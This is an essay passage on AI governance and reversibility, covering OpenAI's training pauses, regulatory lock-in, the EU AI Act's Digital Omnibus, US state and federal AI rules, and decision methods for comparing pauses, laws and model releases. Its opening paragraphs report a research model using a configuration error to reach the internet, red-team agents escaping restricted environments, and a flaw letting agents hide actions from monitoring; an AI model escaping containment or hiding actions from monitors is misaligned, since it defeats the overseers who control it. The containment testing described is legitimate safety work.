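About three weeks after the restart, a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused training again for 11 days, this time also stopping internal use of its most advanced models. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra during the pause. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's statement that training and internal use resumed on 1 October.

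OpenAI used the second pause to have teams of AI agents try to escape from its own systems. The agents found unknown software flaws, got out of their restricted environments and reached the live internet. The company repaired the flaws and barred internet access before resuming training. During the pause it learned only about containing existing models, which is a much easier problem than making a superintelligence safe. It could perhaps have run the same tests without stopping the training, though with more risk in the meantime.

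The pauses also show that a company can resume quickly. OpenAI still had its staff, computers and customers, and it needed no one else's consent. A month later, the halt no longer affected the company's ability to train models, though its timetable was presumably still behind by the days lost.

Resuming training does not prove that the problem was solved. The first restart came after a security overhaul, and a model got out again within weeks. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a trial review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had repaired all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the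 repairs. OpenAI itself decided when to stop, what counted as safe enough, and whether it had met that standard.

These events provide very little evidence about an international halt. Two weeks is too short to test the worry about sudden jumps, since at the rates used above chips would improve by about 1 per cent in that time and algorithms by about 4 per cent. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to start again, so its pauses were never likely to become permanent, whereas governments running a treaty might have no such reasons. The halts also did not bind anyone else, so nobody had to check on a distrusted rival or persuade one to resume. In Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, speaks of an urgent need to prepare for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI".

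### What decides whether a pause preserves options

How reversible a pause is depends largely on what the people who pause give up. A company that halts training for two weeks loses two weeks, but if the United States alone halted for six months, it could lose its whole lead, which it can use only once. If Bostrom is right that safety work goes fastest at the end of development, using the lead now would rule out a better use later. If Dickens is right that companies will never stop when there is the most money to be made, that later use would never happen anyway.

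For a worldwide ban, the main quantities are how much it reduces the risk of catastrophe and how likely it is to become permanent. Let a future with safe superintelligence be worth 1, a catastrophe 0, and a future in which nobody ever builds advanced AI 0.3. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent now and would be 5 per cent after the ban, and let *L* be the chance that the ban never ends. Leaving aside the deaths during the wait, the ban is better if

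0.95(1 − *L*) + 0.3*L* > 0.8

which holds when *L* is below about 23 per cent. If the risk today is only 10 per cent, *L* must be below about 8 per cent. Someone who thinks that life without superintelligence would be nearly as good can accept a much higher *L*, and someone who gives most weight to people now alive will accept less.

The sum depends on the ban working. If a secret project continues in a country that cares less about safety, the risk may rise during the pause, and the governments that complied would have given up their influence over what gets built. Whether inspectors can find such a project depends partly on technical facts about chips and data centres, which governments can investigate before they ban anything.

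## Regulating AI early and revising the rules later

Governments can regulate AI without halting its development, for example by requiring companies to publish safety plans or report serious incidents. Regulating early may seem cautious because a legislature can repeal such laws, but critics reply that early rules tend to survive long after people notice their flaws. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay on AI governance, calls regulatory regimes "much stickier and more path-dependent than you might expect". If this is right, an early law can create lock-in, where a choice becomes very hard or impossible to change.

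### How rules become hard to change

Suppose a state requires companies that sell software for screening job applicants to test it for bias. The tests cost each company $3 million to set up and $200,000 a year to run. Once ten companies have complied, repeal would save each of them only the $200,000 a year, because the $3 million is already spent. Repeal would also let new competitors enter the market without spending the $3 million. The ten companies may therefore defend a rule that they once opposed.

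Consultants who sell the tests and agency staff whose jobs depend on enforcing the rule also gain from it, and they know exactly what they would lose if it were repealed. The people who would gain from repeal, such as someone who might have founded an eleventh company, are scattered and may not know that the rule affects them.

US federal laws are also hard to repeal because the House, the Senate and the president normally all have to agree. If each has an independent 60 per cent chance of wanting repeal, all three will want it only about 22 per cent of the time. Winter and Bullock note that just 27 bills became federal law in 2023. New laws are equally hard to pass because they need the same agreement, so the lack of a rule is as difficult to change as a bad rule.

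Copying also makes rules harder to change. A company that operates in five states wants the same rules in all of them, so a state that improves its own rule will hear complaints about inconsistency. Legislators also copy definitions. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 required reporting on models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. New York's RAISE Act, an AI safety law summarised in National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, uses the same threshold. So does the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). If 10²⁶ turns out to be the wrong threshold, several legislatures will have to change it.

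### The Collingridge dilemma

The case for regulating early anyway comes from a dilemma that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive. One of his examples was the car. In 1908 a British royal commission thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. The commission could not have written sensible rules about exhaust fumes, and by the time people understood the fumes, whole suburbs depended on cars.

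Leaving a technology unregulated can lock it in, just as rules can lock in a mistake. If the state does not regulate software that screens job applicants for ten years, employers will have dismissed the staff who used to read applications. Vendors will have built products whose rejections cannot be explained, and they will have enough money to lobby against any law that requires an explanation.

Some invented numbers show how the two kinds of lock-in compare. Suppose that complying with an early rule costs 1. If the rule turns out to be necessary and the state has waited, adding it later costs 10. If it turns out to be unnecessary and nobody manages to repeal it, it costs a further 5. Let *p* be the probability that the rule is necessary and *s* the probability that an unnecessary rule stays in force. Regulating early is better if

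1 + 5*s*(1 − *p*) < 10*p*

Regulating early is better when *p* is above 10 per cent if the state is sure to repeal a needless rule (*s* = 0), and when *p* is above 40 per cent if repeal is impossible (*s* = 1). Stickiness is therefore a reason to hesitate, but the cost of adding the rule late matters as much. If that cost were 50 instead of 10, regulating early would be better at any *p* above about 11 per cent, even if repeal were impossible.

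The sum leaves out the possibility that the early rule addresses the wrong problem. Winter and Bullock give the example of the US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which tried to regulate home taping. The personal computer made the law mostly obsolete almost at once.

Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions they can easily correct, and to keep looking for signs that those decisions need correcting. How much this advice helps depends on how often governments correct their laws.

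### How often governments end what they start

Berry, Burden and Howell (2010), in *After Enactment*, tested the common belief that US federal programmes last for ever. They examined all 2,059 programmes that Congress established between 1971 and 2003, looking for those that later Congresses had ended, restructured or cut. They found that terminations and restructurings were frequent. A Congress was most likely to end or alter programmes inherited from one with a very different balance of parties. The University of Chicago's *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation* mentions a spike in programme terminations during the first year of the Reagan administration.

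These findings are strong evidence that laws do not last forever, but they apply only partly to regulation. Most programmes spend public money, so Congress can weaken one by cutting its funding. A rule that makes companies test their software costs the treasury very little, and it stays in force until there are enough votes to repeal it.

The speed at which AI changes matters too. If 5 per cent of laws ended every year, 40 per cent would be gone within ten years, and a historian could reasonably call that common. But a company subject to an outdated rule would have only about a 10 per cent chance of seeing it end within two years, which is a long time in AI.

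The finding about party balance may soon get a new test. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House. However, the new majority will have little to repeal, because federal AI policy has mostly come from the White House.

### What has happened to AI rules so far

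Policy that comes from a president is the easiest to undo. Donald Trump revoked the Biden order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, without needing a vote. This later led the Commerce Department to abandon a rule it had proposed under the order, which would have burdened hardly anyone. The rule would have required developers of the most advanced models to report their safety tests and how they protected their model weights. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. None of the AI companies that commented had objected to the basic idea, though some conservatives disputed its legal basis.

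Other parts of the policy lasted. The institute the Biden administration set up to test models survived under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and state legislators kept using the 10²⁶ figure. A later president could restore the reports by another order, but officials would not have the experience they would have gained from reading them in 2025 and 2026.

#### The European Union's AI Act

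The European Union amended a full statute almost as quickly. Its AI Act of 2024 puts the heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use for hiring or banks use to judge credit. Most of these duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, suggested postponing them. The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties were due to begin.

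The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the official reasons for the delay were that technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

Changing the content of the duties was harder than changing the dates. The Commission wanted to drop the requirement that companies make sure their staff understand AI, but Parliament and the member states kept a weaker version, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). They also rejected the Commission's attempt to relax the test for using sensitive personal data to detect bias. They took machinery out of the direct scope of the high-risk rules and banned AI tools that make sexual images of people without their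 consent, according to Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026).

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo thinks the Act overregulates high-risk systems. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says they only gave Brussels more time. Her complaint supports the stickiness claim, since two years after the Act passed, its legislators could agree to postpone the main duties but not to rethink them.

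Postponing the duties had a lasting effect because it allowed more systems to qualify for an exemption. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly, although separate terms apply to systems for public authorities. A hiring tool launched in October 2027 could therefore escape the duties for as long as its design doesn't change significantly. If companies launch 20 such products a month, a sixteen-month delay will exempt up to 320 more of them. Legislators could still remove the exemption, but by then employers would have bought the products expecting it to last.

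#### The computing threshold

The AI Act also sets a threshold that its drafters meant to be easy to change. If training a general-purpose model took more than 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk" and puts extra duties on its developer. The Commission can amend the threshold by a delegated act, which needs no new law but which Parliament or the member states can block.

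The statute itself regulates models rather than the companies that make them, so the Commission can't change that choice this way. Winter and Bullock observe that regulating models has already caused confusion, because it is often unclear whether someone who modifies a model has made a new one with its own legal duties.

The Commission can change the threshold, but it must first decide what the threshold is for, because that determines whether to raise or lower it. At the threefold yearly fall in computing needs that Scher and colleagues cite, a model that took 10²⁵ operations to train in 2024 would take about 10²⁴ in 2026. The Commission would then have to lower the threshold to keep covering models of the same ability. To keep covering only the most advanced models, it would probably have to raise the threshold, because companies keep spending more on training.

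#### American state laws

New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody knows yet how hard it will be to amend, but people already have a stake in it. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* describes a new state office to implement the law, a registration portal, and a research centre with $55 million in funding that will help review companies' frameworks. The attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit in November 2026.

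Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and, before its main requirements took effect, replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower one based on giving people notice. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department had sued over the old law, but that no court had ruled.

The largest changes in Colorado and the EU thus came just before companies would have had to comply. That fits the account of lock-in above, since at that stage companies have spent less and agencies have not started enforcing. It suggests that a legislature has its best chance to correct a law after passing it and before it applies, though two cases can't establish this. The EU's duty on staff training is a partial exception, because legislators softened it after it had begun to apply in February 2025.

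#### Attempts to override the states

Federal politicians have tried for more than a year to stop states from regulating AI (pre-emption). In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 an executive order told the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for certain broadband funds. The White House published a legislative framework in March 2026, and in July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that some state AI laws conflict with federal regulation. None of these measures is a statute, and although the president could easily announce a policy against state laws, most of those laws remain in place.

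The FRONTIER Act would bar states from putting new obligations on AI developers in three areas, including incident reporting. One of its sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, is now rewriting it so that it overrides only weaker state laws. If Congress set a 72-hour limit for reporting incidents, her version would override California's 15-day limit but let a state that required reports within 24 hours keep its rule.

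Winter and Bullock opposed the 2025 moratorium because it would have overridden state laws without replacing them. Since Congress passes so few laws, it would probably not have reversed the ban or passed replacements soon. Winter and Bullock would let states regulate by default and have Congress override particular laws once it has decided on a federal approach.

But state laws also become entrenched. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Matt Schruers, who leads a trade association of technology companies, complains that some states require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal data they would need to do it. His association counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025. Each one gives somebody a reason to resist a national rule, and in November 2026 the National Governors Association asked Congress to preserve the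 states' authority (*Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*, PYMNTS).

### Radical Optionality

Winter and Bullock's essay is an attempt to escape the Collingridge dilemma. They propose that governments avoid heavy regulation for now and spend freely on the ability to regulate well later. Their argument rests on four assumptions:

1. AI could bring a change as large as the industrial revolution within ten years.
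2. Nobody knows what such AI will be able to do, or how best to govern it.
3. Because it will have military uses, governments will have to oversee it to some degree.
4. Building the institutions to do this takes years, so governments can't wait until the AI exists.

They want companies to publish safety policies, report sensitive details privately to a government office, and have auditors check both. They would also protect employees who report dangers, pay for government testing of models, help companies guard their model weights against theft, and recruit more experts than present laws require. They argue that these steps would burden companies very little and be useful whether AI turned out to be dangerous or harmless.

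The word "radical" refers to scale, since they think governments should spend almost unlimited money, effort and political capital on such measures. Even if a measure has a 95 per cent chance of being wasted, they write, a 5 per cent chance of some good effect would justify its cost a thousand times over. That would require the good effect to be worth 20,000 times the cost. This may be true of a measure that prevents a catastrophe, but "some good effect" could also mean a slightly better report. Political capital is also scarcer than money, since a senator who uses it on hiring rules has less for anything else.

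Winter and Bullock answer several objections, including that officials with more power to regulate will find reasons to use it. They accept the risk but think oversight by elected politicians can contain it, and they point out that most of their measures only gather information or people. They left out wider emergency powers because a government could abuse them.

Winter and Bullock do not directly answer the objection that waiting to regulate also commits us. While a government hires experts, companies build AI into hospitals and banks, people organise their work around it, and developers publish models that nobody can recall. An expert agency may understand all this and still be unable to reverse it. Winter and Bullock warn that governments may miss the decisive window if they start building capacity only once the dangers are obvious. Governments could also miss it by waiting that long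 to write rules.

Their argument against the moratorium adds to this problem. They say Congress passes so little legislation that it would be unlikely to undo a ban on state laws, but their plan needs Congress to pass strong rules quickly if the danger becomes clear. Reversing a choice takes ability, legal authority and will, and their measures mostly supply ability.

An "if-then" rule is a partial remedy. A legislature passes it now, but it takes effect only if a stated event occurs. For example, a law could require a licence for any model that passes a particular test of skill at making biological weapons. Companies would bear almost no cost until then, and the government would not need a new vote in the middle of a crisis. Such rules would answer much of the objection for dangers that someone can describe in advance, but they would not help with dangers that no one foresees, such as exhaust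 fumes in 1908.

### Devices for keeping rules revisable

Legislators can also write a rule so that it is easier to change, which lowers *s* in the inequality above.

A law with a sunset clause expires on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The legislative hurdles that make an ordinary law hard to repeal therefore make this one hard to keep, and a good law can end because legislators fail to act. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share information about hacking threats, lapsed for several weeks in the autumn of 2025 when Congress missed the date. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reports that a draft AI bill of June 2026 would have extended the act through fiscal 2035. Putting a renewal inside a larger bill avoids an accidental lapse, but legislators may then vote for it without asking whether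 the old law works.

Sunset clauses help only if bad rules are more likely to expire than good ones. Suppose a useful rule with no organised supporters has a 70 per cent chance of renewal every three years, and a bad rule that protects a rich industry has a 90 per cent chance. After three renewal decisions, the useful rule has a 34 per cent chance of still being in force and the bad one has a 73 per cent chance.

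The same draft bill would have overridden state laws on AI development for only three years. The states would then have regained their powers, but they could not have recovered the lost time. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI". He has a point, although the proposal is easier to reverse than the ten-year moratorium was.

**Review dates.** A law can instead order somebody to evaluate it by a certain date. This produces evidence without the danger of an accidental lapse, but nobody has to act on the result. Officials who review their own rule also have a reason to find that it works. A review is also less informative if the rule has not been in force for long. If the EU reviewed its high-risk duties at the end of 2028, it would have thirteen months of evidence about stand-alone systems under the current timetable, compared with more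 than two years under the original one.

New York requires large developers to review their own safety frameworks at least once a year. They must always have a framework, but they can change its contents as the technology changes. A developer under commercial pressure can use the same freedom to weaken its promises.

**Delegated thresholds.** Legislators can let an agency set and update a threshold, as the EU did for computing power, but they may prefer to fix it themselves. Earlier versions of California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, let regulators define which models were covered. The final version covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, probably to reassure small companies. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly spent under $6 million on the final training run of the model behind its R1 system, which rivalled the best available,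 so a fixed threshold like the bill's would not have covered it.

The small companies' worry was reasonable, though, because a threshold that an agency can lower next year gives them little assurance. An agency can also raise a threshold until no model meets it, which would end the rule without a vote to repeal it. In the United States, recent Supreme Court decisions have limited how much of this kind of authority Congress can give agencies.

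**Trials.** A government can try a rule on a few companies or in one place. The AI Act requires each member state to do this by setting up a regulatory sandbox, where companies test AI systems under official supervision. The Omnibus postponed the deadline for the sandboxes to August 2027, so governments will learn about the rules from them later than planned.

American states are running a larger, unplanned trial. California gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident, New York will give them 72 hours, and Illinois will require independent audits. Fiefia calls the states "laboratories of democracy". Comparing them will reveal less than that phrase suggests if developers follow the strictest rule everywhere, because their behaviour will then be the same in every state. Serious incidents may also be too rare to compare. If each state had two or three a year, it could take a decade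 to tell whether the shorter deadline had prevented any harm, and by then companies would have built their reporting systems around that deadline.

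## Comparing a pause, a law and a model release

A government that doesn't know how AI will turn out can pause its development, regulate it, or let companies go on releasing models. If it prefers what it can undo, it has to compare options with very different effects. The table below assumes that a company pauses training for about two weeks and that an international pause lasts for years. The entries are rough judgements, and someone with better evidence could dispute several of them.

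| Act | Variable that matters | Time to restore it | Cost | Who can do it | What fades unaided | What stays for good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company's pause | Training of new models | Days | Small | The company | Its resolve, as rivals catch up | Lost weeks, and some of its lead |
| An international pause | Training of new models | Months or years | Large | The governments in charge, together | Compliance, if enforcement weakens | Deaths that earlier cures would have prevented |
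| A law with an expiry date | Companies' legal duties | Until the date, or sooner by repeal | None if it lapses | The legislature, by repealing it or doing nothing | The whole duty | Money spent on complying, and copies in other laws |
| A law without one | Companies' legal duties | As long as repeal takes | The effort of winning a vote | The legislature, by repealing it | Little | Money spent on complying, and copies in other laws |
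| Release through a company's servers | Outsiders' access to the model | An afternoon | Lost sales and angry users | The company | The model's advantage, as rivals catch up | Saved answers, and models trained on them |
| Open-weight release | Outsiders' access to the model | Never | No sum is enough | Nobody | The model's advantage, as rivals catch up | The same, plus every copy of the file |
| Carrying on as now | How hard it is to slow AI down | Longer the later anyone starts | Rises as people come to rely on AI | Governments and leading companies, together | Little | Published models, and any harm they do |

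Carrying on as now is presumably the baseline for the other six acts. Measured against itself, it would have no effect to reverse, so it would look perfectly reversible. The last row therefore compares it with slower development.

### When one act is plainly more reversible

*Multi-criteria analysis*, a 2009 British government manual, defines one option as dominating another if it does at least as well on every criterion and better on at least one. We can apply this definition to reversibility if both acts affect the same variable, but only three of the 21 possible pairs of acts in the table share one.

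Releasing a model through servers is better than open-weight release on the time and cost of reversal and on who can reverse it. It is no worse on which effects fade, because any effect that lasts after a server release also lasts after an open-weight one.

A law with an expiry date dominates the same law without one, because the legislature can repeal either and the expiry date gives the law a second way to end. The comparison covers only what legislators can do, which may differ from what they will do. They might not bother to repeal a law that lapses in two years, but might repeal a permanent one before then.

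The two pauses are harder to rank. If all that matters is how easily training can resume, the company's pause is better in every column. But the company also loses two weeks of its lead, while companies that all stop together lose no lead over one another, so neither pause dominates once we count the lead. Adding a criterion can remove a dominance ranking but cannot reverse it, because the act that was ahead is still ahead on the old criteria. This makes dominance safer than counting reachable states, which ranked the quarry or the farm first depending on who wrote the list.

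Most people would also say that a two-week pause is more reversible than publishing a model's weights. I think they are right, but they are judging that a few lost weeks matter less than permanent copies of a powerful model, not relying on dominance.

A dominated act may still be the best one, because the table above leaves out benefits. The UK Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) says that discarding a dominated option can be premature when the criteria leave out cost. Researchers who need to examine a model's internals may gain so much from open weights that releasing them is worthwhile even though nobody can undo it.

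### A ranking that flips with the horizon

Acts that affect the same variable can still be impossible to rank. Suppose an education ministry orders schools to stop using an AI tutor (Act A), and the tutor's maker ends its free version (Act B). Both later reverse their decisions. The table gives invented figures for the residual effect one year and ten years after the reversal.

| Variable, and who reverses the acts | A, year 1 | A, year 10 | B, year 1 | B, year 10 | More reversible |
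|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils using the tutor; each act reversed by whoever took it | 40% | 5% | 10% | 10% | B at first, A later |
| Rival tutors on the market; each act reversed by whoever took it | 70% | 70% | 30% | 30% | B |
| Pupils using the tutor; the ministry tries to reverse both | 40% | 5% | 65% | 65% | A |
| Pupils using the tutor; the company tries to reverse both | 100% | 100% | 10% | 10% | B |

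In the first row, schools return slowly after the ministry's order because they have signed contracts with other suppliers. When the free version comes back, most pupils return at once, but a tenth never do because they have found something else. B is more reversible than A in the short run but less reversible in the long run.

If A's residual effect shrinks at a steady rate, it halves every three years and reaches 10 per cent in year seven. Anyone who cares only about a single date should call B more reversible if that date is before year seven and A if it is later. "The long run" is still ambiguous, because it could mean the effect left at a late date or the total loss up to then. By year ten A has the smaller remaining effect, but pupils have lost more under it. The yearly percentages up to that point add up to about 175 for A and 100 for B, and A's running total stays higher until the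 twentieth year.

If we count rival tutors instead, B is more reversible at both dates, because the ministry's order also drove small rival companies out of business, and most never reopened.

The result also depends on who does the reversing. The ministry can lift its order, but it can't make the company offer a free version. At best it can buy licences for some pupils, which leaves 65 per cent of B's effect in place. The company can restore the free version but can't lift the order. So A is more reversible for the ministry at both dates, and B is more reversible for the company.

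More research would not rank A and B in the first row, because we have assumed that we already know every figure. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (Cailloux and Destercke, 2017) distinguishes cases where there is no preference to discover from cases where a complete ranking exists but we don't know enough to state it. If nobody knows how long governments would take to lift an international pause, it makes sense to investigate. A small trial can help, and MichaelA recommends one partly because it can show how reversible the full act would be. But a trial can't settle whether the ministry should care more about year one or year ten.

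### Choosing without a complete ranking

The ministry may have to act before it has settled that question. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, notes that people sometimes have to choose whether or not they have finished judging. There are several ways to choose without a finished judgment, and each has a drawback.

#### Fix the horizon and the variable in advance

Officials can name the variable, the date and the person responsible for reversal before anyone has the figures. *Multi-criteria analysis* recommends stating a time horizon so that people can tell temporary effects from permanent ones, and it allows a different horizon for each criterion. If the ministry decided to measure the effects on pupils after one year and on rival tutors after ten, B would be more reversible on both. The ministry could not later switch to the ten-year figure for pupils to make its own order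 look better.

The drawback is that whoever chooses the horizon may also determine the result. If pupils are the variable, any horizon that ends before year seven favours B. A fixed list also leaves out effects that nobody foresaw, and a ten-year horizon excludes harm in year eleven.

Officials can decide which acts are reversible enough instead of ranking them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes "satisficing", or choosing an option that is good enough, which some philosophers defend even when a better one is available. If the standard is a residual effect below 15 per cent after five years, B passes and A, at about 16 per cent, fails. A would pass if the standard were 17 per cent.

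#### Rank only the clear cases

The best option usually means one that is at least as good as every other. Sen's alternative, maximization, requires only that no other option be better than the one chosen. If reversibility were all that mattered, a government following this rule would reject open-weight release in favour of release through servers, and a permanent law in favour of the same law with an expiry date. It could then choose any of the five remaining acts.

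This avoids false precision but leaves most of the decision open. A decision-maker can sometimes narrow it by stating only some preferences. Cailloux and Destercke describe methods that accept a ranking only if it holds under every set of preferences consistent with what someone has said so far. With such a method, a ministry that can't name an exact horizon but is sure it cares only about dates after year seven can rank A above B on the number of pupils.

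Free choice between unranked acts can also lead to a worse plan through a series of permitted changes. Suppose an adviser plans for A and then switches to B, which the rule permits because neither is better at both dates. Someone then offers a slightly worse version of A that leaves 42 per cent after one year and 6 per cent after ten. The adviser may switch again, because 6 per cent is less than B's 10 per cent, and would then have a plan that is worse than A at both dates.

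The philosopher John Broome replies, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, that someone who chooses B over A has also rejected every worse version of A. The adviser should therefore refuse the last switch or admit that turning down A was a mistake. This works if the same person makes both choices, but a new government that inherits B may see no reason to honour its predecessor's rejection of A.

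A rule that the status quo wins whenever two options can't be compared would stop the switching altogether. Cailloux and Destercke mention a 2005 model of choice by Yusufcan Masatlioglu and Efe Ok that works this way. In the comparison of pauses, laws and releases, however, the rule would make carrying on as now beat every other act, because none of them shares its variable. A government that adopted the rule would favour the status quo without having to argue for it.

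#### Weigh the lasting effect by how bad it could be

Almost every act has some effects that can't be undone, so a government can ask how bad those effects might be. Suppose a two-week pause by one company is certain to lose benefits worth 2 units, and an open-weight release has a 1 per cent chance of causing lasting harm worth 10,000 units. The expected losses are 2 and 100 units, so the pause is much safer. Expected loss lets us compare acts that affect different variables.

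But if the chance of harm is 1 in 10,000, the release has an expected loss of 1 and looks safer than the pause. As with the cholera cure and the nerve-gas recipe, the ranking depends on an estimate of the danger, which the government may not have. The government may still find it easier to estimate how bad a few named lasting effects could be than to predict everything that might follow.

The Government Analysis Function cautions against weighting criteria by how important their names sound. People may give safety a very high weight even if the options hardly differ on it. They are just as likely to give "irreversibility" a high weight, even when comparing two laws that would leave residual effects of 3 and 5 per cent. The organisation's guide recommends swing weighting, in which people judge how much the full change from the worst level to the best matters.

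People's answers also depend on how they are asked. Cailloux and Destercke describe a study by Amos Tversky and colleagues that compared two programmes for a polluted beach. One would clean it completely for $750,000 a year, and the other would clean part of it for $250,000. When people had to choose one, 48 per cent picked the complete clean-up. Another group filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally good, and only 12 per cent of their answers favoured the complete clean-up.

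Agrawal (2015), in *Qualitative Decision Methods for Multi-Attribute Decision Making*, adds that weighted rankings can change when someone adds an option. For example, a planner might score each act from 0 for the worst to 100 for the best at each date, with a weight of 0.4 on year one and 0.6 on year ten. On the number of pupils, A beats B by 60 to 40. The planner then adds Act C, which leaves 50 per cent after one year and 55 per cent after ten. C is worse than both A and B at both dates, so it now scores 0 at each. This raises the score for B's 10 per cent in year ten from 0 to 90, and B beats A by 94 to 70.

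The planner mistakenly kept the old weights on a new scale. The gap between the best and worst acts in year ten has grown from 5 to 50 percentage points, so year ten should have a larger weight. If the planner adjusts both weights in proportion to the gaps, A stays ahead.

Some effects may be so bad that advantages elsewhere can't make up for them. Cailloux and Destercke describe methods with a veto, in which one option ranks above another only if it does better on enough criteria and is not much worse on any. A government could use a veto to prevent an act that risks lasting catastrophe from ranking first merely because it is quick and cheap. Someone still has to decide how bad an effect must be to trigger the veto. If any permanent loss is enough, the veto excludes every act in the table, including carrying on as now.
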